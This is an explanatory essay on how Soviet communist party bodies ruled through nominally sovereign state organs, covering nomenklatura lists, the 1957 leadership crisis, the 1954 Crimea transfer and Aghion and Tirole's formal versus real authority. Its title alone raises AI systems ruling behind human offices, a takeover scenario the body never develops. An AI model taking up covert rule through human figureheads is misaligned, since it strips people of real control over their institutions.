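# Communist party rule through nominal state organs, and whether AI rule behind human offices would be hidden or openly accepted

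## The two hierarchies of a communist state

A communist state is one in which a single communist party governs permanently and directs the other public institutions. On paper, it usually resembles a parliamentary republic: citizens elect councils, the national council makes laws and appoints a cabinet, and a head of state receives ambassadors. The party has a parallel hierarchy, with its own congress, committees and full-time staff. Its leaders decide what the council will pass and what the cabinet will do, although the state holds the legal authority. This arrangement is called party-state dualism.

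The Soviet Union had the first system of this kind. Most later communist states copied its institutions, often under nearly the same names, so it helps to learn the Soviet ones first.

### The state ladder

*Soviet* is the Russian word for council. Villages, towns, districts, provinces, the fifteen republics and the Union as a whole each had one. Voters elected the local soviets every two years and the higher ones every four. Each ballot carried one name, which party officials had chosen in advance. Voters could reject the candidate by crossing out the name in a booth, but according to the CIA's 1973 handbook *National Intelligence Survey 26; Soviet Union; Government and Politics*, merely entering the booth marked a person as doubtful. Official turnout in 1970 was 99.96 per cent of some 153 million voters.

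The Supreme Soviet stood at the top of the state hierarchy. Under the *1936 Constitution of the USSR* (1936), in force until 1977, it was the "highest organ of state authority" and the only body with the power to legislate. It had two equal chambers, one with seats allotted by population and the other representing the republics and national territories. Soviet doctrine rejected the separation of powers, so the Supreme Soviet was supposed to be the source of all state authority. It chose two smaller bodies to do most of the work.

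The Supreme Soviet's Presidium acted for it between sessions. It could issue decrees, ratify treaties, appoint ambassadors, replace ministers (subject to later confirmation) and annul government orders that broke the law. Foreigners called the Presidium's chairman the president.

The Council of Ministers was the cabinet, and its chairman was the premier. It answered to the Supreme Soviet and, between sessions, to the Presidium. Until 1946 it was called the Council of People's Commissars, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Government*. The cabinet had wide reach in the planned economy, and in 1973 there were separate ministries for the fish industry, the gas industry and tractor building.

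The legal order of importance was therefore Supreme Soviet, Presidium, Council of Ministers. The CIA judged that the real order was roughly the reverse. Officials observed the constitution's forms, but the Supreme Soviet met only about twice a year, for a few days, and unanimously passed whatever came before it. The Presidium had never used its power to annul a government decree. When a decree conflicted with a law, the authorities changed the law to fit. Even the Council of Ministers seldom made decisions as a body, because an inner group of the premier and his deputies met every week and made them instead.

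### The party ladder

In 1973 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union had about 15 million members, a little over 9 per cent of the people old enough to join. Each belonged to a primary organisation, typically at a workplace such as a factory, farm, army unit or ministry. District and city committees were above these, followed by provincial committees and then the central committees of the republics (the Russian republic had none, and Moscow ran it directly). The party followed the same territorial divisions as the state, so a provincial soviet had a provincial party committee beside it.

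Like the state, the party worked differently in practice from how its rules described. The party congress was nominally supreme. From 1971 the rules required a congress every five years, and that year's had 4,740 voting delegates. Delegates were formally chosen through successive levels of elections, starting in the primary organisations, but central officials controlled these elections, and the congress ratified policies that the leadership had already decided.

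Each congress elected a Central Committee to run the party until the next one. Its members included the party's leaders, ministers, regional party chiefs and the heads of mass organisations, along with a few workers and peasants for show. The committee held two or three short meetings a year, called plenums, and at most of them it approved what the leadership had decided. It mattered when the leaders disagreed. Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the party since 1953, lost his majority among the top leaders in 1957, but he appealed to the Central Committee and stayed in power. He appealed to it again in October 1964, and it rejected him.

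The Politburo was the small committee that took the main political decisions. From 1952 to 1966 it was called the Presidium, a name it shared with a state body. In 1973 it had sixteen full members and seven candidates, who could speak but not vote. The CIA believed that it met at least weekly and settled most questions by consensus. Eight of the sixteen full members were party executives, seven held state posts and one headed the trade unions. The most important government ministers therefore took part in the party's decisions as members of its leadership.

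The Secretariat was the party's central office. Its ten secretaries supervised the departments of the Central Committee, whose full-time staff formed the core of the apparatus. The departments gathered information, worked out the details of policy and checked whether ministries carried it out. The Secretariat also chose the people for every significant post in party and state, using the lists known as the nomenklatura.

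The general secretary headed the party. The Politburo had no official chairman, but the general secretary convened it, set its agenda and presided. According to the CIA's *Leonid Brezhnev* (1969), he summed up the discussion and announced the consensus as a ruling, and the members voted only when there was no consensus. He also controlled which Politburo resolutions became public. Foreign analysts inferred much of this about closed meetings, and the CIA hedged it with "apparently". The evidence that the party ranked above the government is stronger, because Soviet publications stated it.

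### The Soviet Union in 1975

The three men who held the three top posts in 1975 all sat in the Politburo, and two of them had a strong legal claim to be running the country.

| Holder | Post | On paper | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonid Brezhnev | General secretary of the party | No powers under the constitution | Chaired the Politburo, supervised appointments through the Secretariat, headed the Defence Council and led summit diplomacy |
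| Nikolai Podgorny | Chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet (head of state) | Headed the body that exercised supreme state authority between sessions | Held a largely ceremonial office, with some voice in foreign policy and defence |
| Aleksei Kosygin | Chairman of the Council of Ministers (premier) | Headed the highest executive organ | Managed the economy within the Politburo's policies, with a say in defence and foreign affairs |

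On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, an agreement on security, trade and human rights in Europe. The Ford Library Museum lists the signatories with their titles, nearly all of which are state offices such as president or prime minister. Leonid Brezhnev, who signed for the Soviet Union, is listed as General Secretary of the Communist Party. The leaders of East Germany, Hungary and Poland also appear under party titles. The party leaders of Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia appear under state titles because they had also taken a top state post.

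Brezhnev had a seat on the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, but he held no state post that gave him a legal basis for summit meetings. The CIA had pointed this out two years earlier, when he was already meeting the American, French and West German leaders. It called the meetings legally incongruous but an accurate picture of who had power in Moscow. Western governments evidently agreed, since their leaders negotiated with the party's general secretary even though the Soviet Union had a head of state and a premier.

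Podgorny's career shows that the Soviet presidency carried less power than a senior party post. After Khrushchev's fall, he was a senior party secretary with his own following and a possible rival to Brezhnev. In December 1965 he became head of state. This was a promotion in protocol, but the CIA treated it as the defeat of a weakened contender, and he soon lost his place in the Secretariat as well. Brezhnev had himself been moved into the presidency in 1960 and gave it up in July 1964 to become, in effect, Khrushchev's second in the party, according to Archontology, a reference site on officeholders. Three months later he became party leader. In June 1977 he forced Podgorny out and took back the presidency while remaining party leader.

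Kosygin is a harder case because he was more than a figurehead. Khrushchev had been both party leader and premier, and when he fell his colleagues agreed to divide the two jobs so that nobody could again hold so much power. For some months Brezhnev and Kosygin received almost equal billing. By the end of 1966 Brezhnev was clearly ahead, but Kosygin remained in the Politburo's inner circle of five and had real responsibility for the economy. However, the major policies he carried out were decided by the Politburo, which Brezhnev chaired and where Kosygin was one of sixteen members.

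Analysts of Soviet politics seem to have assumed that the party ranked above the state. Brezhnev addressed the Central Committee on 16 December 1974, and the Supreme Soviet assembled on the 18th. Analysts noticed the empty day between the meetings and wondered if the party session had ended early, but they did not find it odd that the party had met first. Brezhnev then went into hospital. The CIA's *Brezhnev's Position* (1975), a memorandum of 15 January, discussed who would take over if he retired and named Andrei Kirilenko, a party secretary, rather than the premier or the head of state.

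### An arrangement nobody planned

The Bolsheviks, the party Vladimir Lenin led to power in October 1917, had no plan for any of this. Weeks before the revolution, Lenin was writing about armed workers supervising officials and technicians, on the model of the Paris Commune of 1871. According to an essay in the New Left Review, the party neither expected nor intended the form of rule that emerged over the next decade.

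The first Soviet government was the Council of People's Commissars, or Sovnarkom, chaired by Lenin. The party then had little central administration. This changed between 1918 and 1920, when civil war and foreign intervention forced the leaders to move people and orders around a collapsing country. The party's Eighth Congress made the Politburo a standing body in 1919. The Secretariat added departments for records, postings, propaganda and contact with local committees. By 1921–22 the Secretariat was taking over appointments in the state as well as the party, and government officials routinely asked the Politburo before they acted.

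Lenin complained about the habit to the party's congress on 27 March 1922, in a report printed in 1925 in his *Eleventh Congress Of The R.C.P.(B.)*. His example was a purchase of canned meat. Moscow was starving, a French trader had offered tins for Soviet currency, and a consumers' co-operative wanted to buy them. Lev Kamenev, a Politburo member, took the question to the Politburo, which passed a resolution on 11 February drawing the foreign trade commissariat's attention to the desirability of importing food. At the end of the month the co-operative still had no meat. The deal went through only after Kamenev spoke personally to Leonid Krasin, the commissar for foreign trade. Two investigations found no one to blame. Lenin asked sarcastically how 4,700 responsible officials could be expected to buy food without the Politburo's consent.

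Lenin said that business from the Sovnarkom was being "dragged before the Political Bureau", and that there was no easy formal remedy, because the country had only one governing party and no one could forbid its members to complain to its leadership. Anyone who lost an argument inside the government could therefore appeal to the party leadership. Lenin also blamed himself, because he had been the main link between the two bodies, and the "two wheels" stopped turning together when he fell ill. He wanted the Politburo to be freed of minor matters, commissars to take responsibility for their own decisions, and the Sovnarkom to have more prestige.

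The Marxists Internet Archive credits Lenin with seeking a government independent of the party apparatus, against his colleague Grigory Zinoviev, who regarded the Politburo as the principal body of the state. Lenin's 1922 report supports only a weaker version of this claim, because in it he also said that all difficult questions of state should go to the Politburo. He objected to cases like the canned meat going there, and to their effect on the officials who should have handled them, but not to party supremacy.

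His remedy failed. Stalin became general secretary that spring, Lenin's health collapsed, and after Lenin died in January 1924 the Sovnarkom's standing fell further. The *First Union Constitution*, which came into force that year, made the Congress of Soviets the supreme organ of power and did not mention the party. By the mid-1920s the Politburo and the Secretariat clearly dominated the system, and in 1926 Stalin publicly justified the arrangement.

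The party bodies lost their dominance in Stalin's later years, when he ruled through the secret police and a few close associates. The Central Committee met only three times in a decade. The arrangement in place in 1975 was largely one that his successors had restored after 1953, partly for their own safety.

### Where the model spread

Some sixteen other countries adopted Soviet-style institutions. Most of the European ones did so after the Second World War: Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Albania and Yugoslavia. In Asia, Mongolia, China, North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia adopted them, as did Cuba in the Americas. Local names varied. China's counterpart to the Supreme Soviet is the National People's Congress, and Vietnam's is the National Assembly. A few countries, including China and East Germany, allowed minor parties if they accepted communist leadership.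 Five communist states remain in 2026: China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam.

Soviet citizens knew who really ruled, unlike the public in most stories of power behind the throne. Newspapers put the general secretary ahead of the premier, textbooks taught that the party led, and the general secretary signed treaties under his party title. But the Politburo met in secret, and the Supreme Soviet still voted as though it were making the decisions.

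## Formal authority and real authority

Soviet law gave the right to decide to one set of people, but another set made most of the decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. The two can belong to different people in ordinary organisations too. Shareholders own a company but have limited control over its board, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. The gap is therefore not unique to communism, although in the communist states it was unusually wide and lasted for decades.

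### Telling them apart

Anyone can find out who has formal authority by reading the constitution or the company's charter. Real authority is harder to find, because an observer has to infer it from what people do. Three tests help identify who holds it.

The dismissal test is to ask who can remove whom. By law, the Soviet parliament appointed the government, the Sovnarkom. But according to Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, the Sovnarkom had little control over its own membership in the 1930s, and the Politburo chose the commissars (as ministers were then called), their deputies and even the members of the boards under them. In December 1930, Vyacheslav Molotov, who had never worked in government, replaced Aleksei Rykov as premier because Stalin insisted on it. This shows that the premier had a superior in practice, regardless of his constitutional position.

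The refusal test is to ask whose "no" stops a decision. A body that never refuses may be powerless, or it may have a veto so strong that it never has to use it. Aghion and Tirole point out that people who expect to be overruled may not bring their proposals forward at all. The fact that the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet never annulled a government decree would not by itself prove that it was weak, since ministers might have been taking care not to provoke it. Better evidence comes from cases in which it had an obvious reason to refuse, such as a decree that contradicted a law, and the authorities changed the law instead.

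Under the prediction test, real authority belongs to the person whose wishes, if known in advance, would best predict the outcome. This is the most direct of the three tests, but it fails when everybody wants the same thing or says so. In the 1930s, Politburo members voted on proposals by consultation between meetings, and they had the right to object but hardly ever did. An observer who knew only their votes could have predicted policy from any member's vote about as well as from Stalin's. The letters are more informative because they show that Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, Stalin's two chief deputies, kept asking for his opinion and then adopted it. So the test has to use what people wanted before they learned what the leader wanted.

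Aghion and Tirole add a more everyday sign of real authority, which is whom people court. Kamenev was not unusual in taking the canned meat question to the Politburo. Times Higher Education describes a reassessment of Lenin's rule in which power began to shift because ministers found it quicker to get a decision from the Politburo than to struggle with the Sovnarkom's bureaucracy.

### Authority through information

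Aghion and Tirole argue that someone without the right to decide can end up deciding because the person with that right often knows too little to use it.

Their model has a boss, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. Several projects are possible. They look identical to anyone who has not studied them, and some are so bad that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. There are then three cases:

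- The boss is informed. She picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed.
- The boss is uninformed and the subordinate is informed. He proposes his own favourite. She knows it may not be hers, but their interests overlap enough that accepting is better for her than doing nothing, so she accepts.
- Neither is informed, and nothing happens.

The subordinate's proposal prevails in the middle case, when the boss is uninformed (probability 1 − E) and the subordinate is informed (probability e). This case has probability (1 − E)e.

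| | E | e | Boss's choice prevails | Subordinate's proposal prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive boss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overloaded boss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The boss has the same legal powers in both rows. She can always overrule the subordinate, but in the second row he decides about four in five matters.

Whether this hurts her depends on how far she and her subordinate want the same things. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that the same project is best for both. If α is 0.9, the overloaded boss still gets her favourite project about 83 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9), so she can lose nearly all her real authority and hardly notice. If α is 0.2, she gets it about 26 per cent of the time.

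E and e also affect each other, because both people decide how hard to study. Let B be the value to the boss of her favourite project and b the value to the subordinate of his. Learning about the projects gains the boss (1 − αe)B, since without it she would get αeB on average from his proposals. It gains the subordinate (1 − E)b, since his knowledge affects the choice only when she has none. Each studies until the benefit of a little more effort no longer exceeds the burden. With α at 0.8, the boss's gain falls from 0.6B when e is 0.5 to 0.28B when e is 0.9. So she has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is well informed, and he has more reason to become well informed when she investigates less. Overload and urgency have the same effect.

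Part of this fits the Soviet bodies well, since neither the Supreme Soviet nor the party's Central Committee could have studied much of what it approved. The Supreme Soviet met for a few days a year. The Central Committee's members all had full-time jobs elsewhere, and the historian Mark Kramer, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, found that even under Khrushchev the committee never met for more than fifteen days in a year.

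### Authority through careers

But the model assumes that an informed boss always gets her way, so it leaves out the party's power over the deputies, which mattered most in Moscow. If every deputy in the Supreme Soviet had studied a bill and thought it a mistake, E would be 1, and the formula would give the Politburo no chance of getting it passed. In reality the deputies would almost certainly have passed it, because party officials had picked them as candidates and could end their careers.

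These are two different routes to real authority. On the information route, the person with the legal right to decide could refuse a proposal but does not know enough to want to. On the careers route, she may know what she would prefer, but the people making the proposal control whether she keeps her job. More briefings and longer sessions would help with the lack of information but do very little about the threat to her job. The party gained its hold over the state mainly through careers, using the lists of posts described in a later section.

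The leader and his allies also controlled careers inside the party. They chose lower officials, who voted for the delegates to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected the leadership. The historian Robert Daniels called this the "circular flow of power". It explains why the Central Committee nearly always backed the leaders, even though it had the right to overrule them. It also complicates the dismissal test, because the general secretary and the committee could each remove the other.

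Information also conferred real authority in the Soviet Union, but there it tended to favour the state. In September 1931 Stalin complained to Kaganovich about Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry and kept asking the Politburo to revise Sovnarkom decisions. Like the overloaded boss in the model, Stalin feared that the Politburo was becoming a rubber stamp for the commissariats. *Ideologues and Pragmatists* (Stotland 2010) traces the same problem through the Second World War. As the party took on specialised economic and military work, its political officials depended more and more on professionals, and many party members sent to supervise managers became managers themselves. The party could dismiss any one of these specialists, but it was always too short of qualified people to dismiss them all.

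### Stalin and the premiership

Soviet leadership struggles offer a rough test of where real authority lay, because the rivals often held different posts.

Stalin is the obvious example of a leader whose power came from a party office. He became general secretary in April 1922 and led the country for more than a decade without a leading government post. Rykov succeeded Lenin as premier in 1924, and Molotov followed. The Politburo's records, which historians began to read in the 1990s, show that it approved almost every government decree before the government issued it. When party and government issued a decree jointly, Molotov usually signed before Stalin because he was premier, although Stalin held more power.

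However, evidence from the archives also weakens the idea that the office itself was the source of his power. From 1929 Stalin never attended a formal meeting of the Secretariat, and Rees suggests that historians may have exaggerated its importance to him. The Politburo declined too, meeting 47 times in 1932, nine times in 1936 and twice in 1940. Decisions moved to Stalin's Kremlin office, where he saw party leaders, ministers, generals and policemen almost every day when he was in Moscow. His appointments diary for 1924 to 1953 lists more than 7,000 people. By the late 1930s officials obeyed Stalin because of who he was, and his party title probably added little to his authority.

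Stalin later took the premiership himself. The Presidential Library in Russia lists a draft decree of 5 May 1941, in the name of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, releasing Molotov from the post, and Archontology dates Stalin's tenure from the next day. Stalin could already dismiss the premier, but he probably wanted the office mainly because war was approaching. Rees describes another pressure. The number of industrial commissariats had grown from one in 1932 to 22 in 1941, the party bodies could no longer coordinate them, and the work was falling to the Sovnarkom. A leader outside the Sovnarkom risked losing touch with much of what the government did. Stalin evidently thought the premiership was worth having, and he kept it until he died.

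After the war Stalin relied on government bodies even more. Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk argue in *Cold Peace* that he gave the Council of Ministers extensive powers over the economy. According to the Reviews in History review of the book, the council's inner bureau often worked as a genuinely collective body when he was away, debating questions fully and setting up commissions to establish facts. The Central Committee, meanwhile, hardly ever met. In 1950, state officials had more say over economic policy than party officials did.

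This is a counterexample to the rule that party bodies outranked state bodies, but it does not show that the state had become independent. Stalin kept political questions for himself and could take back an economic one when he chose, as he did with the currency reform of 1947. He dismissed Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the state planning agency, in 1949 and had him killed in 1950. By the dismissal test, Stalin held the real authority and used whichever hierarchy suited him.

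### Malenkov and Khrushchev

When Stalin died in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier and was also the senior party secretary. Nine days after Stalin's death, his colleagues made him leave the Secretariat. He remained premier, while Khrushchev took charge of the party's central office and received the title of first secretary in September.

Malenkov kept the wrong post, though this was clear only in hindsight. Lenin and Stalin had both died as head of the government, and Stalin had abolished the title of general secretary the previous October. In January 1955 the Central Committee heard sharp criticism of Malenkov, and he soon lost the premiership to Nikolai Bulganin. He kept his seat in the party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called.

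By 1957 Bulganin had turned against Khrushchev too, as had most of the men at the top of the government. They disliked Khrushchev's attacks on Stalin's record, in which several of them were implicated, and some stood to lose their jobs under his plan to break up the central economic ministries. On 18 June seven men tried to remove him. *'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) lists them by their state posts: the premier, five of his deputies (Malenkov and Molotov among them) and the head of state, Kliment Voroshilov. All seven were among the eleven full members of the party's Presidium. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group*, they expected the Presidium to choose a new leader by itself, as was its practice, and the Central Committee to approve the result.

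Khrushchev's opponents called the meeting at short notice on a Tuesday, when two of his supporters were away. Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, was on army duties 65 kilometres from Moscow, and Leonid Brezhnev later accused Bulganin of arranging this. The full members present were six to two against Khrushchev.

Brown reconstructed what happened next from the unedited transcript of the Central Committee meeting that followed, which differs considerably from the official version. Anastas Mikoyan, the only full member present on Khrushchev's side, whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva that the others were plotting something. Furtseva, a Central Committee secretary who ran the Moscow party organisation, told her fellow secretary Brezhnev that they must get Zhukov. Accounts differ on who telephoned Zhukov, but he raced back by car, and Khrushchev's side got the vote postponed. They then kept the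 speeches going for three days while party secretaries summoned Central Committee members from all over the country and Zhukov supplied military aircraft to bring them. On the Friday, about twenty members got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded that the full committee decide.

The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June, sided with Khrushchev and condemned Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich as an "anti-party group". *The Anti-Party Group*, on the site Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, records that the conspirators had to leave the Presidium and take minor state posts. Running the government had not given them the means to remove the head of the party. The Supreme Soviet, which legally appointed the premier, played no part.

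The episode also shows that the party had its own gap between formal and real authority. Kramer found draft resolutions, written days before the Central Committee met, which already recorded that the committee had adopted them unanimously. June 1957 was the only time from the mid-1920s onwards that the leaders had failed to agree on the result beforehand. The committee's right to overrule the leaders had been close to a formality for thirty years, but it decided the outcome once they split.

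### The post or the politician

Did Khrushchev win because of the office he held, or because he and his friends played their hand well?

The case that Khrushchev's office gave him real power rests on who was voting. He had spent four years running the party's appointments. The CIA's *Attached Memorandum entitled THE KHRUSHCHEV PURGE* called the Central Committee "Khrushchev-packed" and judged that most of the regional party apparatus was loyal to him. It added that regional officials benefited from his decentralisation plan, so gratitude for their jobs was probably not their only motive. His opponents ran ministries, which did not supply enough votes.

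Khrushchev's victory was close, however. Mikoyan told the Central Committee that two or three hours could have changed history. Kramer thinks Khrushchev knew that the committee would support him if it met, while Brown argues that even then the outcome was unsettled. Her evidence, mostly the order of the speakers and the caution of Khrushchev's side, is suggestive but fairly thin. Her account of the days before the meeting is more persuasive. A friendly Central Committee could not help Khrushchev until it met, and getting it to meet took quick thinking and help from the defence minister and the KGB, neither of them under the Secretariat's command.

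Other cases suggest that holding the office was not enough to give someone real authority. Elena Stasova, Nikolai Krestinsky and Molotov each headed the party's central office between 1919 and 1922, and nobody regarded any of them as the country's leader. In October 1964 Khrushchev was both first secretary and premier, and he lost both posts when the rest of the leadership and the Central Committee turned against him.

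Most plausibly, the office gave its holder a large body of people who owed him their careers, and it took a capable politician to build up that support and use it. After Lenin, nobody led the Soviet Union for long without first controlling the party apparatus. But only a handful of leadership contests took place, and most of the contenders had worked in that apparatus at some point, so these cases cannot clearly show how much of a leader's power came from the post and how much from his own ability. Deng Xiaoping later led China without holding the top post in either the party or the state.

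### Bagehot, Loewenstein and Fraenkel

Three older ideas resemble party-state dualism closely enough to cause confusion.

Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist, divided the British system in *The English Constitution* (1867) into dignified parts, which win the people's reverence, and efficient parts, which do the governing. He counted Queen Victoria among the dignified parts and the cabinet among the efficient ones. The Supreme Soviet resembled the British monarch in formally approving decisions made elsewhere; no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. But the British cabinet consists of public officeholders who need the confidence of the House of Commons, which brought down a government by a single vote in March 1979. The Supreme Soviet, like the elected chambers of other communist states, was itself a dignified part and had no such power over the Politburo.

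Karl Loewenstein, a German-born constitutional scholar, classified constitutions in the 1950s by how far they actually govern political life. Rulers obey a normative constitution. A nominal constitution is legally in force but remains a goal, because conditions in the country do not yet allow people to live by it. A semantic constitution operates fully but merely puts the existing distribution of power into legal form, for the benefit of those who hold it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 is nearest to the semantic type, since the authorities went through its forms and it did nothing to restrain them. It fits awkwardly, though, because it named the Supreme Soviet as the highest power and mentioned the party only in passing. Loewenstein's labels describe the relation between a constitution and power in general, so a general or a ruling family can also have a semantic constitution. Party-state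 dualism is narrower, because it specifies who decides in place of the constitutional bodies and how those people are organised.

Ernst Fraenkel's *The Dual State* (1941) has the most similar name but a different subject. Fraenkel practised law in Berlin under the Nazis until he fled in 1938. He described a "normative state", in which courts and officials applied the law to ordinary matters such as contracts and property, and a "prerogative state", in which the authorities did as they liked with anyone whose case they chose to call political. He was distinguishing law from arbitrary power, not the state from the party. The Soviet secret police of the 1930s show that a state organ could exercise arbitrary power. They were part of the People's Commissariat of Internal Affairs, for which the Sovnarkom was formally responsible, though the Politburo dealt directly with their work, and they arrested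 and shot people with very little regard for law.

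## How party decisions became acts of state

The Politburo had no legal power to appoint a minister, move a border or pass a budget. When it decided to do any of these, a state organ with that power had to sign or vote. The party ensured this in several ways, most importantly by choosing who held posts in those organs.

### The lists of posts

Lenin told the party congress of 1922 that the Central Committee could not direct policy if it lost the right to assign people to posts. During the civil war the party's central office had transferred officials much as an army transfers its officers. A local committee that needed a secretary would receive one from Moscow and then elect the newcomer. After the war the leaders turned this emergency practice into a procedure. According to *Nomenklaturnaia politika TsK VKP(b)* (Boldovsky and Pivovarov 2024), a study of the party's archives, the first twelve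 lists of posts that nobody could fill without the Central Committee's approval date from 1923. A commission under Molotov and Kaganovich had drawn up the lists, which covered posts in party, government and industry.

The party reworked the lists in 1925. *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948* (Lewin, 2003) describes who approved appointments under each one. The Politburo made the final decision on posts on List No. 1, after the Secretariat and the Orgburo (a committee for organisation and staffing) had considered the candidate. Posts on List No. 2 needed only the approval of the Central Committee's personnel department. A further list covered elective posts, such as seats on the leading bodies of the soviets, and special commissions approved the candidates for these before the vote.

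By the late 1940s, a ministerial appointment went roughly as follows. Someone, often the government itself, proposed a name. The personnel department, then called the Cadres Directorate, got out the candidate's file, which held questionnaires, index cards and a written assessment that the candidate's employer was supposed to renew every year. The Directorate sent its recommendation to the Secretariat, and the Politburo made the final decision for posts this senior. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet then issued a decree appointing the minister, as the constitution required. For less important jobs, a lower party office decided and a minister signed the order. When a provincial soviet needed a chairman, its deputies elected the person the party had already approved.

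The central lists grew enormously before the Second World War and then shrank.

| Date | Posts on the central lists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1926 | 1,535 | Lewin |
| March 1939 | 21,891 | Boldovsky and Pivovarov |
| December 1940 | 83,388 | Boldovsky and Pivovarov |
| May 1941 | 127,879 | Boldovsky and Pivovarov |
| Mid-1946 | 41,883 | Lewin |

These figures are approximate. The Directorate's deputy head, B. S. Revsky, warned in 1941 that its counts could be off by as much as a tenth. The totals also mix different kinds of posts. Pivovarov (2021) distinguishes the main list, for which the party's top bodies approved each appointment by resolution, from a registration list, for which the apparatus only had to receive the details.

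The list's rapid growth after 1939 followed the Great Terror, which had wrecked both party and state offices. The leadership ordered a review of everyone in a responsible job and kept adding jobs to it. The list came to include ship captains, foreign correspondents of the TASS news agency, heads of university departments and section editors on the national newspapers. Boldovsky and Pivovarov suggest that the party was trying to include every post of any significance in the country. Its personnel staff could not cope. On 9 June 1941 Revsky proposed cutting the list to about 68,000 posts, of which some 14,000 were military and 6,000 belonged to the NKVD, the security and police ministry. The NKVD's share included the commandants and chief engineers of labour camps. The party secretaries sent the draft back for more work. Germany invaded on 22 June, and the secretaries never approved the draft.

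Below the central lists, republics, provinces, cities and ministries kept their own, and Lewin puts the total at more than a million posts. The Moscow city committee had 4,309 posts on its list in 1947. Its bureau decided 2,727 and its personnel department negotiated another 708, while the remaining 874 needed the Central Committee's consent. Other communist states copied the method. *Cadre Rotation* (Szakadát, 1994) reports that each party committee in Hungary had a "cadre jurisdictional list", and that the Central Committee passed a new resolution on the lists every three or four years.

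### Votes and paperwork

Choosing the deputies did not guarantee how they would vote, so the party also organised its members inside elected bodies. The communists in a soviet formed a party group, known until the 1930s as a fraction, which answered to the party committee outside. The party's rules of December 1919 required members to vote unanimously in the full assembly on any question the group had already decided, and members who voted differently faced punishment. This applied democratic centralism, the doctrine that a minority must submit to the majority and lower party bodies must obey higher ones. Where communists held most of the seats, the party committee could get a resolution through the soviet by instructing the group. Communists held most of the seats in the Supreme Soviet, and party officials had picked the other deputies too.

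The departments of the Central Committee oversaw the thousands of ministry decisions that never came to a vote. Each department covered a branch of government, such as heavy industry, transport or agriculture, and a separate one handled the security agencies. A ministry official therefore had two superiors, the minister and a party official who covered the same industry and could affect the minister's career.

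In 1946 the party tried to manage without most of this. Aleksei Kuznetsov, the Central Committee secretary for personnel, announced that the central apparatus would stop dealing with the economy directly. It closed its departments for agriculture and transport, and the Cadres Directorate was to concentrate on personnel. By early 1949 the specialised departments were back, with 115 ministries divided among them. Lewin thinks party officials were drawn back in because the economy was organised by branch. That seems right, since it is hard to judge the head of the coal industry without looking at how much coal the mines produce.

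The most direct link between party and state was a person who held office in both. A premier who sat in the Politburo heard a decision as a party leader and then carried it out as head of the government. The two hierarchies could nearly merge in a crisis. Archontology's *Presidium of the Central Committee* records that on 5 March 1953, the day Stalin died, the Central Committee, the Council of Ministers and the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet held a joint session to choose the party's new leading committee, although the party's rules gave that power to the Central Committee alone.

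### The transfer of Crimea, 1954

Early in 1954 the Soviet leaders moved the province of Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one. Enough documents are now public to trace the decision from the party to its publication in the newspaper.

On 25 January the party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, considered the transfer and approved a draft decree in the name of a different Presidium, that of the Supreme Soviet. The 1936 constitution barred changes to a republic's territory without its consent, so the two republics now had to ask for the transfer.

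- On 5 February the RSFSR Council of Ministers, the government of the Russian republic, asked the Presidium of the republic's Supreme Soviet to consider the transfer and take a suitable decree to the Union authorities.
- The Presidium of the RSFSR Supreme Soviet decreed the transfer. It gave as reasons the shared economy of Crimea and Ukraine, their nearness and their close economic and cultural ties, and it submitted the decree to its Ukrainian counterpart for approval.
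- On 13 February the Presidium of the Ukrainian SSR Supreme Soviet asked the Presidium of the USSR Supreme Soviet to make the transfer.
- The Union's Presidium issued the decree, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed it on the front page on 27 February.

The party leadership approved a draft of the final decree eleven days before the Russian government made the first formal request. The published decree, the Presidium of the USSR Supreme Soviet's *Transfer of Crimea* (1954), does not mention the party. It gives almost the same reasons as the Russian decree and approves the "joint presentation" of the two republics, so anyone who read only this text would have thought that Russia and Ukraine had proposed the transfer and the Union had agreed.

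The documents do not rule out private consultation with the republics' leaders before 25 January, and those leaders were themselves senior in the party. Aleksandr Puzanov, who signed the Russian government's request, and Demyan Korotchenko, who signed the Ukrainian one, had both sat in the party's Presidium in the last months of Stalin's life, Puzanov as a candidate member and Korotchenko as a full member. But the order of events makes it very unlikely that the state bodies were free to refuse. Between 5 and 27 February, four of them followed the correct legal steps to reach a result that the party leaders had already put in writing.

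The party also issued decisions through the government rather than the legislature. Rees found that most government decrees of the 1930s had gone through the Politburo first, though they were issued in the government's name alone. For large economic measures, the leaders often preferred a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The government's name gave the decree legal force, and the party's name obliged every communist in the country to help carry it out. Readers could see that the party had taken part, but not which side had made the decision.

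### The same devices in China

China adopted most of this system. The Organisation Department of the Central Committee does the job that the Cadres Directorate did in the Soviet Union, and elections conform to its choices. Sperber's *Partido y Estado en China* (2023) notes that the central leadership selects the members of a provincial party committee before the provincial congress meets to elect them, as the Soviet leadership did under Brezhnev.

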